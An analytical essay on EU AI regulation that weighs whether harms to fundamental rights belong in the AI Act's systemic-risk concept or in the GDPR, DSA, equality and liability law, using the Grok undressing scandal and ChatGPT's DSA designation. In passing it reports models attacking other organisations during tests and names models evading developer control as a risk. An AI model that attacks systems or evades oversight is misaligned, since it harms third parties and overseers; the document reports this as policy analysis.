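The GDPR comes closest to doing what the drafters assumed. It applies to a company that trains a model on personal data, however small the model or its user base. According to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked X, Elon Musk's social network, in November 2026 to stop training AI models on information about other people that X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. POLITICO reported that X had confirmed the suspension. The regulator did not need to show that the practice affected the market or involved a risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

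It is harder to say whether the GDPR still applies after training, because a model contains numerical parameters, not a file on each person. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if people are very unlikely to extract personal data from it or obtain such data through their questions. CDT emphasises that authorities must judge each model individually, and that the Board's list of possible safeguards is neither compulsory nor complete.

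CDT wanted the Code to make those safeguards standard practice, which would have helped authorities enforce the GDPR. This is a good answer to the drafters because it treats the two sets of rules as complementary. A data protection authority could still decide whether a provider had broken the law, but it would have comparable tests from every signatory.

The GDPR is weaker against inferences that models make about people. If an employer uses a model to infer from an employee's messages whether she is pregnant, the employer is processing her personal data and must obey the GDPR. But if the employer runs the model on its own computers, the company that trained the model may have no GDPR duty for that use, even if it could have trained the model to refuse.

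### Equality and liability law

The drafters did not name the EU's equality directives, the laws that prohibit discrimination at work. These apply to employers whether or not they use AI. A rejected applicant must present facts that suggest discrimination before the employer has to disprove it, and someone who has seen only one rejection rarely has such facts. Even a successful claim would not change the model that other employers use.

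Suing the model's provider is unlikely to be easier. DLA Piper reports that member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules, which cover software and AI and do not require victims to prove fault. But victims can claim compensation only for certain kinds of damage, and discrimination or a breach of privacy does not qualify by itself. The Commission also proposed a directive to help people harmed by AI prove their claims, but formally withdrew it in October 2025.

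### Platform law and ChatGPT

CDT argued that the DSA would reach few model providers, since a company would have to both develop a model and run a very large platform or search engine that relied on it. This limitation became less significant on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot in this category (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include assessing and mitigating negative effects on fundamental rights (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

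OpenAI will therefore find it much harder to leave discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression out of its DSA assessment than out of its framework under the Code.

The DSA designation may not cover everything people do with ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it rests on the search function's 159.1 million users, about three and a half times the threshold, but many conversations involve no search. They think the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. Even if it does not count as one, they argue, the assessment should consider how training data and the ranking of answers affect the information people receive.

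They also point out that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge the company's safeguards, whereas the Code gives outside evaluators access only for risks that the provider has identified.

The DSA does little to address rights harms in hiring. A recruiter who pastes CVs into ChatGPT may never use its search function, and a screening company that builds its own product on an OpenAI model does not use ChatGPT. A provider that mainly sells its models to other businesses may never run a service large enough for designation. CDT also cites an early analysis of the platforms' first DSA reports, which found that the reports focused on what users do and neglected risks from the design of the services.

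The DMA is the weakest of the laws the drafters named because, as CDT notes, it contains no duty to assess or monitor effects on fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI could eventually become a gatekeeper, but the DMA still would not require it to do either.

### The case for leaving rights to other laws

The drafters' argument could hold even if the other laws have gaps, as long as the burden of a further assessment by the model's provider would outweigh its benefits. OpenAI, for example, could have to examine much the same privacy risk under the GDPR, the DSA and the Code, and different authorities might disagree. The legislators shared this concern in 2026, when they wrote in the Omnibus that supervision should not create "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement".

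Other regulators also have more experience with rights than the AI Office, which the European Commission set up only in 2024. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) draws on the regulator's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, which included automated decisions, children's data and companies' legal basis for using data.

Many harms to rights depend on context, and this is the best point in the drafters' favour. Whether unequal treatment is unlawful can depend on the job, the employer's instructions and the reasons for the difference, none of which the company that trained the model knows. A theatre may have good reasons to prefer young applicants for the part of Romeo, but a bank usually has no good reason to prefer young cashiers.

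This is a convincing reason to let employers and courts decide what is lawful, but a less convincing one for the provider not to test the model. The provider can measure whether the model rates equally good applications differently, and it is usually the only company that can correct the problem for every product at once. It could also use the same test results for several laws, which would reduce the duplication.

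The drafters did not apply their argument to every risk, either. Cyber offence and harmful manipulation both stayed on the mandatory list, although hacking is a crime throughout the EU and the Act itself bans certain manipulative AI systems. The drafters evidently thought that the model's provider should act early on these risks, even though other laws dealt with the harm later.

### The sexualised images made with Grok

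In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask the Grok chatbot to undress people in ordinary photographs. xAI, which makes Grok, belongs to the same group as X. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the victims included women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which put the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

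The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal DSA investigation on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform. The Commission also asked whether X had sent it a special risk report before adding them. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that Ireland's media regulator would be associated with the investigation.

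More than ten months later, Vergnolle still treats the outcome as open. X has been fined €120 million under the DSA, but for breaching transparency rules. The US government is supporting Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

Vergnolle found that X had not mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk in any of its three annual risk reports. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If so, the DSA did cover the harm, but X left it out of its assessment, much as a signatory of the Code can drop a risk to rights at the first stage.

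The Commission's announcement mentions only duties under the DSA, not the AI Act's systemic-risk rules, which the Commission could not enforce until August 2026. As a signatory of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, xAI had to consider such images as a possible risk, but it could have argued that weaker models produce them too. If the images came from a separate image model, xAI had to assess that model under these rules only if it was itself a systemic-risk model.

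Parliament and the Council responded in 2026 by adding a ban that was not in the Commission's original Omnibus proposal. Their recitals do not mention Grok, but they refer to the "widespread use" of systems that generate such images, so the scandal was almost certainly a major reason for the ban.

Since 2 December 2026, companies may not market AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers a general-purpose system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. This second rule would probably have covered Grok as it worked in January. Users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make such material.

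The ban applies to AI systems, so it does not directly bind a company that supplies only a model. But the legislators' examples of precautions include cleaning training data and training a model to refuse, which often only the model's provider can do. A company that builds an image app therefore has a strong reason to choose a model whose provider has already taken these precautions.

The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of AI systems built on a model from the same group of companies, with some exceptions, and of AI systems embedded in very large platforms. It would therefore supervise Grok on X. But for embedded systems, the legislators made the platform's DSA assessment the "first point of entry", and X's assessments had left Grok out. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards, although authorities need the company's consent to use information gathered under one law to enforce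 the other.

Enforcement of the ban has only just begun. The Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another rule when it could have enforced the DSA more vigorously.

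The ban partly supports the drafters' argument, because the legislators dealt with a serious harm to rights through the rules on AI systems and left the definition of systemic risk unchanged. But the legislators also thought a new prohibition was urgently needed, which suggests that the laws in force when the drafters made their argument were not enough. A similar ban would be difficult for hiring bias, because a single rejection, unlike a single fake image, is very weak evidence of harm.

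## Whether one concept can serve both rights and catastrophic hazards

Article 3(65) uses the term "systemic risk" for both discrimination and the risk of a biological attack, and the Code applies the same procedure to both. It is unclear whether a provider can assess the two in the same way, and this would be unclear even if no other law dealt with harm to rights. Specialists disagree about whether treating them alike helps protect rights, sidelines them, distracts from safety or leaves the law uncertain.

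### Whether a right can be treated as a risk

A risk manager estimates how likely and how severe a harm would be, combines the two, and accepts any risk below a set limit. The simplest method is to multiply them. Certain harm to 100 people then counts the same as a 1-in-10,000 chance of the same harm to a million people, because the expected number of victims is 100 in both cases.

A court that applies Article 52(1) of the Charter starts from an interference with a particular person's right. It examines whether the law provides for the interference, whether the essence of the right survives, and whether the measure genuinely serves a public interest or protects other people's rights. The measure must also be necessary, meaning that no milder one would work equally well, and its burden must be proportionate to its aim. Legislators and public authorities must pass this test, and ordinary laws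 set similar tests for companies. For example, an employer whose selection method puts a minority at a disadvantage must show that the method pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

Risk assessment and balancing tests both consider how serious a harm is, what purpose the activity serves and whether a safer alternative exists. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies them in turn to the example of software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. The assessor first works out the size of the risk from the severity and likelihood of the harm, taking into account factors that make it more likely and those that make it less likely, such as preventive measures. The assessor then weighs the software's benefits against the harm.

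*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that the Act's definition of risk as a "combination" of probability and severity involves balancing. On this interpretation, the assessor weighs the possible harm to rights against the system's purpose, then weighs the remaining risk against the burden of regulating it. The paper also argues that the Act implicitly puts severity first. Multiplying probability by severity would give a very grave but extremely improbable violation a low score, yet the Act treats some effects on rights as unacceptable however improbable they are. The clearest examples are the banned practices, but these concern AI systems, so the argument is weaker for models.

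Putting severity ahead of probability should suit both sides of the debate, since neither accepts simply multiplying the two. Those who worry about catastrophes object that a society may never recover from the worst outcomes, and rights lawyers object that every victim has a separate claim.

Rights and risk management conflict once a risk has fallen below the limit. In the hiring example, the retrained model passed the provider's test although about 1,500 people a year still lost a place on a shortlist. The risk manager's work is finished, but each of those people may still have a legal claim, and they had no say in the limit. Carey draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, which people run through their own decisions, and danger, which comes to them from outside. The provider takes a risk when it releases the model and exposes the applicants to a danger.

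A right can still be the subject of a risk assessment. The GDPR and the DSA already require organisations to assess risks to rights, and an assessment can prevent violations that a court could only compensate for years later. But a low risk estimate does not make a violation lawful. The Code's acceptance criteria determine whether a signatory may release a model, but they cannot settle whether the model's effect on a particular person is justified.

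### Why capability tiers suit weapons better than bias

For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define increasingly dangerous tiers based on what a model can do. For biological weapons, a low tier might cover a model that repeats textbook facts, a middle tier one that solves problems for a trained biologist, and a high tier one that guides a beginner through the whole process. If a well-designed test shows that a model lacks the abilities in the highest tier, that is good evidence that it cannot cause the corresponding harm.

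Bias does not rise with capability in this way. A more capable model may be more or less biased than its predecessor, and further training can change the bias without much changing the model's abilities. A lack of ability does not make a model safe either, because one that barely understands job applications can still rank them unfairly.

Some critics want discrimination on the Code's mandatory list, but the Code requires providers to define capability-based tiers for the risks on that list. For other risks, it allows a different kind of limit if tiers are unsuitable. If discrimination were added under the current rule, providers would have to describe bias in terms of capabilities. They could do so indirectly, by grading how much of a decision the model can take over. The lowest tier might cover a model that comments on an application, and the highest a model that rejects applicants without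 human review. The provider would then tolerate less bias at each higher tier.

Averages can also hide harm to a small minority. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 2% of 10 million valid applications for housing support, and its provider has set a limit of 2.5%. If the model began to reject all 50,000 of these applications that came from one minority, the overall error rate would rise only to 2.49%, and the model would still pass.

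The provider would notice the problem if it measured each group's error rate separately. But it must first choose which groups to examine, and it may overlook people disadvantaged by a combination of characteristics, such as older women from one minority. This difficulty seldom arises with an engineered virus, because an epidemic threatens nearly everyone.

### How well anyone can measure harm to rights

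Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a recent method that rates risks to rights without numbers. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero set it out in a note for the Commission's research ethics team. The note advises scientists who apply for EU research money and is not official guidance. The assessor rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on the likelihood and gravity of the harm, the number of people exposed to it and the difficulty of repairing it. Mantelero does not average the ratings, so a good result for free expression cannot offset a bad one for privacy.

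This avoids false precision and suits the Charter better than a single total would. But two careful assessors could easily disagree about whether a risk is "high" or "very high". The number of people affected still counts, so harm to a small group could receive a lower rating than it deserves. The method also works best when the assessor knows what the AI is for, which a research team usually does but the provider of a general-purpose model often does not.

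Researchers have more direct ways to measure bias, but their findings are hard to generalise. Hacker and colleagues reviewed this work and concluded that the results on model size and bias are mixed, and that bias depends heavily on the model and the context. They cite *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, a 2025 article by Xuechunzi Bai and others. As in the dialect study, a model can pass a test for open prejudice and fail one for hidden prejudice. A provider that may choose its own test can therefore considerably influence the result. Even a valid test of associations shows only that a model links a group with a stereotype, so a further test is needed to show whether that link changes the model's decisions.

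False statements are easier to count but harder to connect with rights. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study of references for systematic reviews, in which GPT-3.5 produced false information in 40% of cases and GPT-4 in 29%. They also cite rates of 17% and 33% for two specialised legal research products. These models are old now, and the figures come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the systems.

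More importantly, an error rate counts every error the same. An invented reference may waste a researcher's afternoon, while ChatGPT's false claim connecting a Norwegian man with the murder of children was an attack on his reputation. A useful measure for rights would have to record how often a model makes damaging claims about identifiable people, how many readers see them and whether the victims can get them corrected.

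In 2024, Hugging Face doubted that a provider could link discrimination to measurable features of a model without knowing how the model would be used. Much of this evidence supports that doubt. But Hugging Face made a similar complaint about the catastrophic risks, writing that developers often measured them through elaborate scenarios with little basis in realistic conditions, and that outsiders could not test the resulting claims. That complaint is somewhat weaker now that models from OpenAI and Anthropic have attacked other organisations during tests. Still, if poor measurement were a reason to leave a risk off the mandatory list, it would have applied to loss of control in 2025 at least as much as to discrimination.

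### How other texts on frontier AI treat rights

California's 2025 law on frontier AI avoids the difficulty by leaving discrimination and privacy out of its central concept, catastrophic risk. The law uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion that OpenAI adopted in its framework, but it also requires the incident to involve one of a few listed dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or other serious conduct without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

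Discrimination does not qualify under this definition, however many people it affects. A developer in California therefore has a much clearer idea of what to assess than one in Europe, but the law's central concept excludes harm that builds up through millions of separate decisions.

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, has no legal force and can set its own scope. Its 2025 edition had separate sections on bias and privacy, alongside biological weapons and loss of control. The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and no longer has separate sections on bias or privacy. Hacker and colleagues cite the 2026 edition when they describe AI safety as a field that deals mainly with extreme societal or existential risks.

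The report's scope narrowed in much the same direction as the Code's mandatory list. A scientific report can narrow its scope without affecting anybody's obligations, but the Code's drafters could not do the same with their list because Article 3(65) still names fundamental rights.

### The case for a single concept

The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, called on governments in March 2026 to manage AI for the public good. They listed biological, chemical and nuclear risks alongside mass surveillance and discrimination, and wrote that AI safety "must be broadened" to include social, political and economic effects. Their statement was not about the AI Act, but the Act's definition of systemic risk is already this broad.

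Supporters of a single concept can point to Article 3(65), which lists fundamental rights beside safety and public security and so gives providers the same mandate to protect all of them. Hacker and colleagues argue that discrimination can meet even the market condition. Biased hiring keeps people out of the jobs that suit them best, and biased credit scoring cuts protected groups off from capital. The best reply is that a provider could have an equal duty to look for bias and for weapons risks, and still need different tests and different limits for each.

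Their next argument is that rights harms and catastrophes often have the same causes. Hacker and colleagues identify four features of systemic risk:

- large scale;
- collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms;
- effects that may be irreversible;
- connections so complex that nobody can fully predict the outcome.

They find all four in large-scale discrimination. For instance, if employers use different models trained on similar data, every employer may reject the same applicant. Autonomous agents built on similar models could likewise all fail at once and disrupt a critical service.

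But even when dangers share causes, the remedy for one can make another worse. A provider might monitor conversations to catch people planning an attack, which intrudes on users' privacy. If it trains a model to refuse dangerous questions about biology, it may also deny lawful information to students. This objection partly supports a single assessment, because separate teams might each ignore the harm their safeguards do to the other's concerns.

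The Commission's advisers on science and ethics also connect the two subjects. On 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They observe that AI is becoming more capable and autonomous while people, organisations and societies become more dependent on it. They use this observation to link safety with human agency, since an autonomous system can both cause an accident and make decisions that people would otherwise make.

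The advisers would let lower-risk applications develop faster, but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. These criteria work for rights as well as catastrophes. An agent that stops welfare payments without human review is highly autonomous, and a family that loses its home as a result cannot easily reverse the harm. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it, and to learn from failures and near misses. Both would help expose bias as well as dangerous capabilities.

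The statement does not remove the tension between the two methods. It calls safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI, which permits no trade-offs. But it also recommends a "proportionate, risk-based approach" that always safeguards fundamental rights, and proportionality consists largely of making trade-offs.

Supporters of a single concept also accept that it excludes isolated harms. Hacker and colleagues do not count a single discriminatory answer as a systemic risk, nor the false claim about the Norwegian man if such cases remain exceptional. Systemic risk can therefore protect rights only where the harm is widespread or collective. A person with an individual complaint has to rely on other laws, even if every provider carries out its assessment perfectly.

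### Whether rights lose out

The opposing view is that the merger harms rights, because lawmakers can say they have covered them while providers concentrate on something else. Hacker and colleagues find that the Code's list of specified risks contains "almost no reference to fundamental rights", apart from the short mention under manipulation. They acknowledge that rights can enter the assessment through the search for other risks, but doubt that providers or the AI Office will use this route much. The public frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic lend that doubt some support, because they are built around the four specified risks.

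Data protection offers a precedent. Under the GDPR, an organisation that plans risky processing must assess the effects on people's rights and freedoms in general, not only on their privacy. But according to the research ethics note that Rijo describes, organisations pay limited attention to other rights in practice. They also tend to justify their decisions in data protection terms, which hides how they dealt with those other rights. An assessment that formally covers everything can narrow to the subject the assessors know best, which is unlikely to be discrimination if they spend most of their time on cyberattacks and biological weapons.

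The definition's focus on advanced capabilities makes it harder for one concept to cover both rights and catastrophic hazards. Hacker and colleagues reluctantly accept a version of the moderate reading, under which a risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. A provider could therefore have to address a modest danger that is growing quickly, but not a severe bias that has been constant for years. They still think large-scale discrimination qualifies, mainly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more.

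If discrimination meets the definition of systemic risk, that is the strongest objection to the claim that the concept itself harms rights. The weakness would then lie in the Code's list and in how providers apply it, and the Commission could correct both without a new law. Rights would probably not have fared better if the definition had not mentioned them. California's frontier AI law, for example, leaves rights out of its definition of risk.

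Hacker and colleagues would remove the market condition and the link to the most advanced models from the legal definition of systemic risk, and decide separately which models should carry the extra duties. Lawmakers could base that decision on computation, benchmark results, release date or company size. They could then exempt small companies without pretending that their models pose no systemic risk. This would be more honest than the present arrangement, but the providers still covered would have more risks to assess.

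### Whether safety loses out

Others fear that a broad concept will weaken the work on catastrophic hazards. Few people can evaluate the most capable models, and if a provider must examine a long list of risks, these specialists have less time for the gravest ones. The provider may then write a short, routine paragraph on every risk, which looks thorough without protecting anyone.

Torchio and Goodger come close to this view when they warn that an overly broad definition of systemic risk could overburden developers and hold back even low-risk models. The Code's chairs had a related concern when they asked the Commission to limit the duties to risks at the frontier. Hacker and colleagues report a worry from the negotiations that rights risks would add uncertainty and make it harder for providers to calculate their costs. But none of them says that providers should ignore rights, and Torchio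 and Goodger even want to add discrimination to the Code's appendix.

The premise that staff are scarce is plausible, at least for the regulator. Torchio and Goodger urge the AI Office to recruit more technical experts, and compare it with Britain's AI Security Institute, which had about 250 employees in 2025. The AI Office's first enforcement steps in 2026 were about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. With more staff, it might have looked into discrimination at the same time.

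But limited resources do not determine which risks deserve priority. Hugging Face used the same premise in 2024 to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that work on remote dangers would leave too few resources for better-documented harms. Shortening the list of risks to save effort therefore requires a further argument about which harms are worse or easier to prevent.

The premise that work on rights takes resources from work on catastrophic hazards is weaker for providers. A specialist in discrimination would rarely otherwise be testing whether a model can help with viruses, and a test for hiring bias costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Some safety work would even benefit, because a company that looks for biased hiring tools by monitoring how customers use its model also learns where the model runs without human supervision.

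The warning about routine paragraphs is harder to dismiss. Hacker and colleagues mention critics who regard the systemic-risk rules as "risk theatre", which gives an impression of control while the actual risks remain undetermined. A longer list could encourage this if providers only had to mention each item, but a short list does not prevent it, since a provider can also write an empty paragraph about cyberattacks. The length of the list matters less than whether the provider must produce test results that someone else can check.

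### Carey's argument that the category is open by design

Carey's objection to the concept is more general. Carey argues that the legislators did not know what general-purpose models would do, and used systemic risk as a flexible category that others could fill in later. In Carey's view, this flexibility, which was meant to keep the law up to date, instead made uncertainty a permanent part of it, in three ways that matter for rights.

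The law depends on scientific knowledge that may not exist yet or may change. Carey gives the example of EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were based on the idea that sparing small fish would prevent overfishing. Experts later questioned this, because catching the larger fish removed those most likely to produce large offspring. The same could happen with AI if regulators set a test for bias that researchers later find misleading.

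The tests that classify models compare new models with older ones or count computation, and neither indicates which harms the legislators wanted to prevent. Carey borrows Luhmann's description of such rules as an "empty formula-like obscurity", which gives the impression of action but leaves the decisions open. A company that complies may then appear trustworthy although nobody has established what the relevant risks are. This criticism goes slightly too far, because Article 3(65) names five protected interests, and a provider that reads it knows that it cannot ignore fundamental rights.

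Finally, the decision about what counts as a systemic risk passes to private companies, which have the technical expertise and help write the rules. Carey expects them to favour risks they can quantify and model, and sees the demotion of rights in the third draft of the Code as evidence. On this view, threats to rights and democracy are more abstract and diffuse than a failure in a medical device.

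The Code's history does not fit that explanation well. The drafters removed discrimination from the mandatory list and kept loss of control, even though researchers had measured discrimination in language models for years and loss of control was much harder to quantify. Specificity to advanced capabilities, the existence of other laws and the wishes of large companies are all more likely explanations. Carey's article also discusses the third draft, not the final Code, which requires providers to search for risks to rights. But the provider still makes the decision at the end of that search, so the point about delegation still holds.

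Laws often use open-ended terms because legislators cannot list every way in which a product might be unsafe or an employer might discriminate. Courts and authorities give those terms meaning through individual cases, so they can become less uncertain over time. The concept of systemic risk could develop in the same way. If the Commission issued a decision on one biased model, every other provider would learn a good deal about what "specific to" and "significant impact" mean.

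For this to happen, somebody has to bring a case, and the evidence is likely to differ between the two kinds of harm. Signatories have to send the AI Office test results on cyber offence, but the Office may have no evidence of discrimination unless an outside researcher, a regulator or a rejected applicant finds the bias first. The open category could therefore become clearer for catastrophic hazards with each new report, but stay almost as vague for fundamental rights as it was in 2023.
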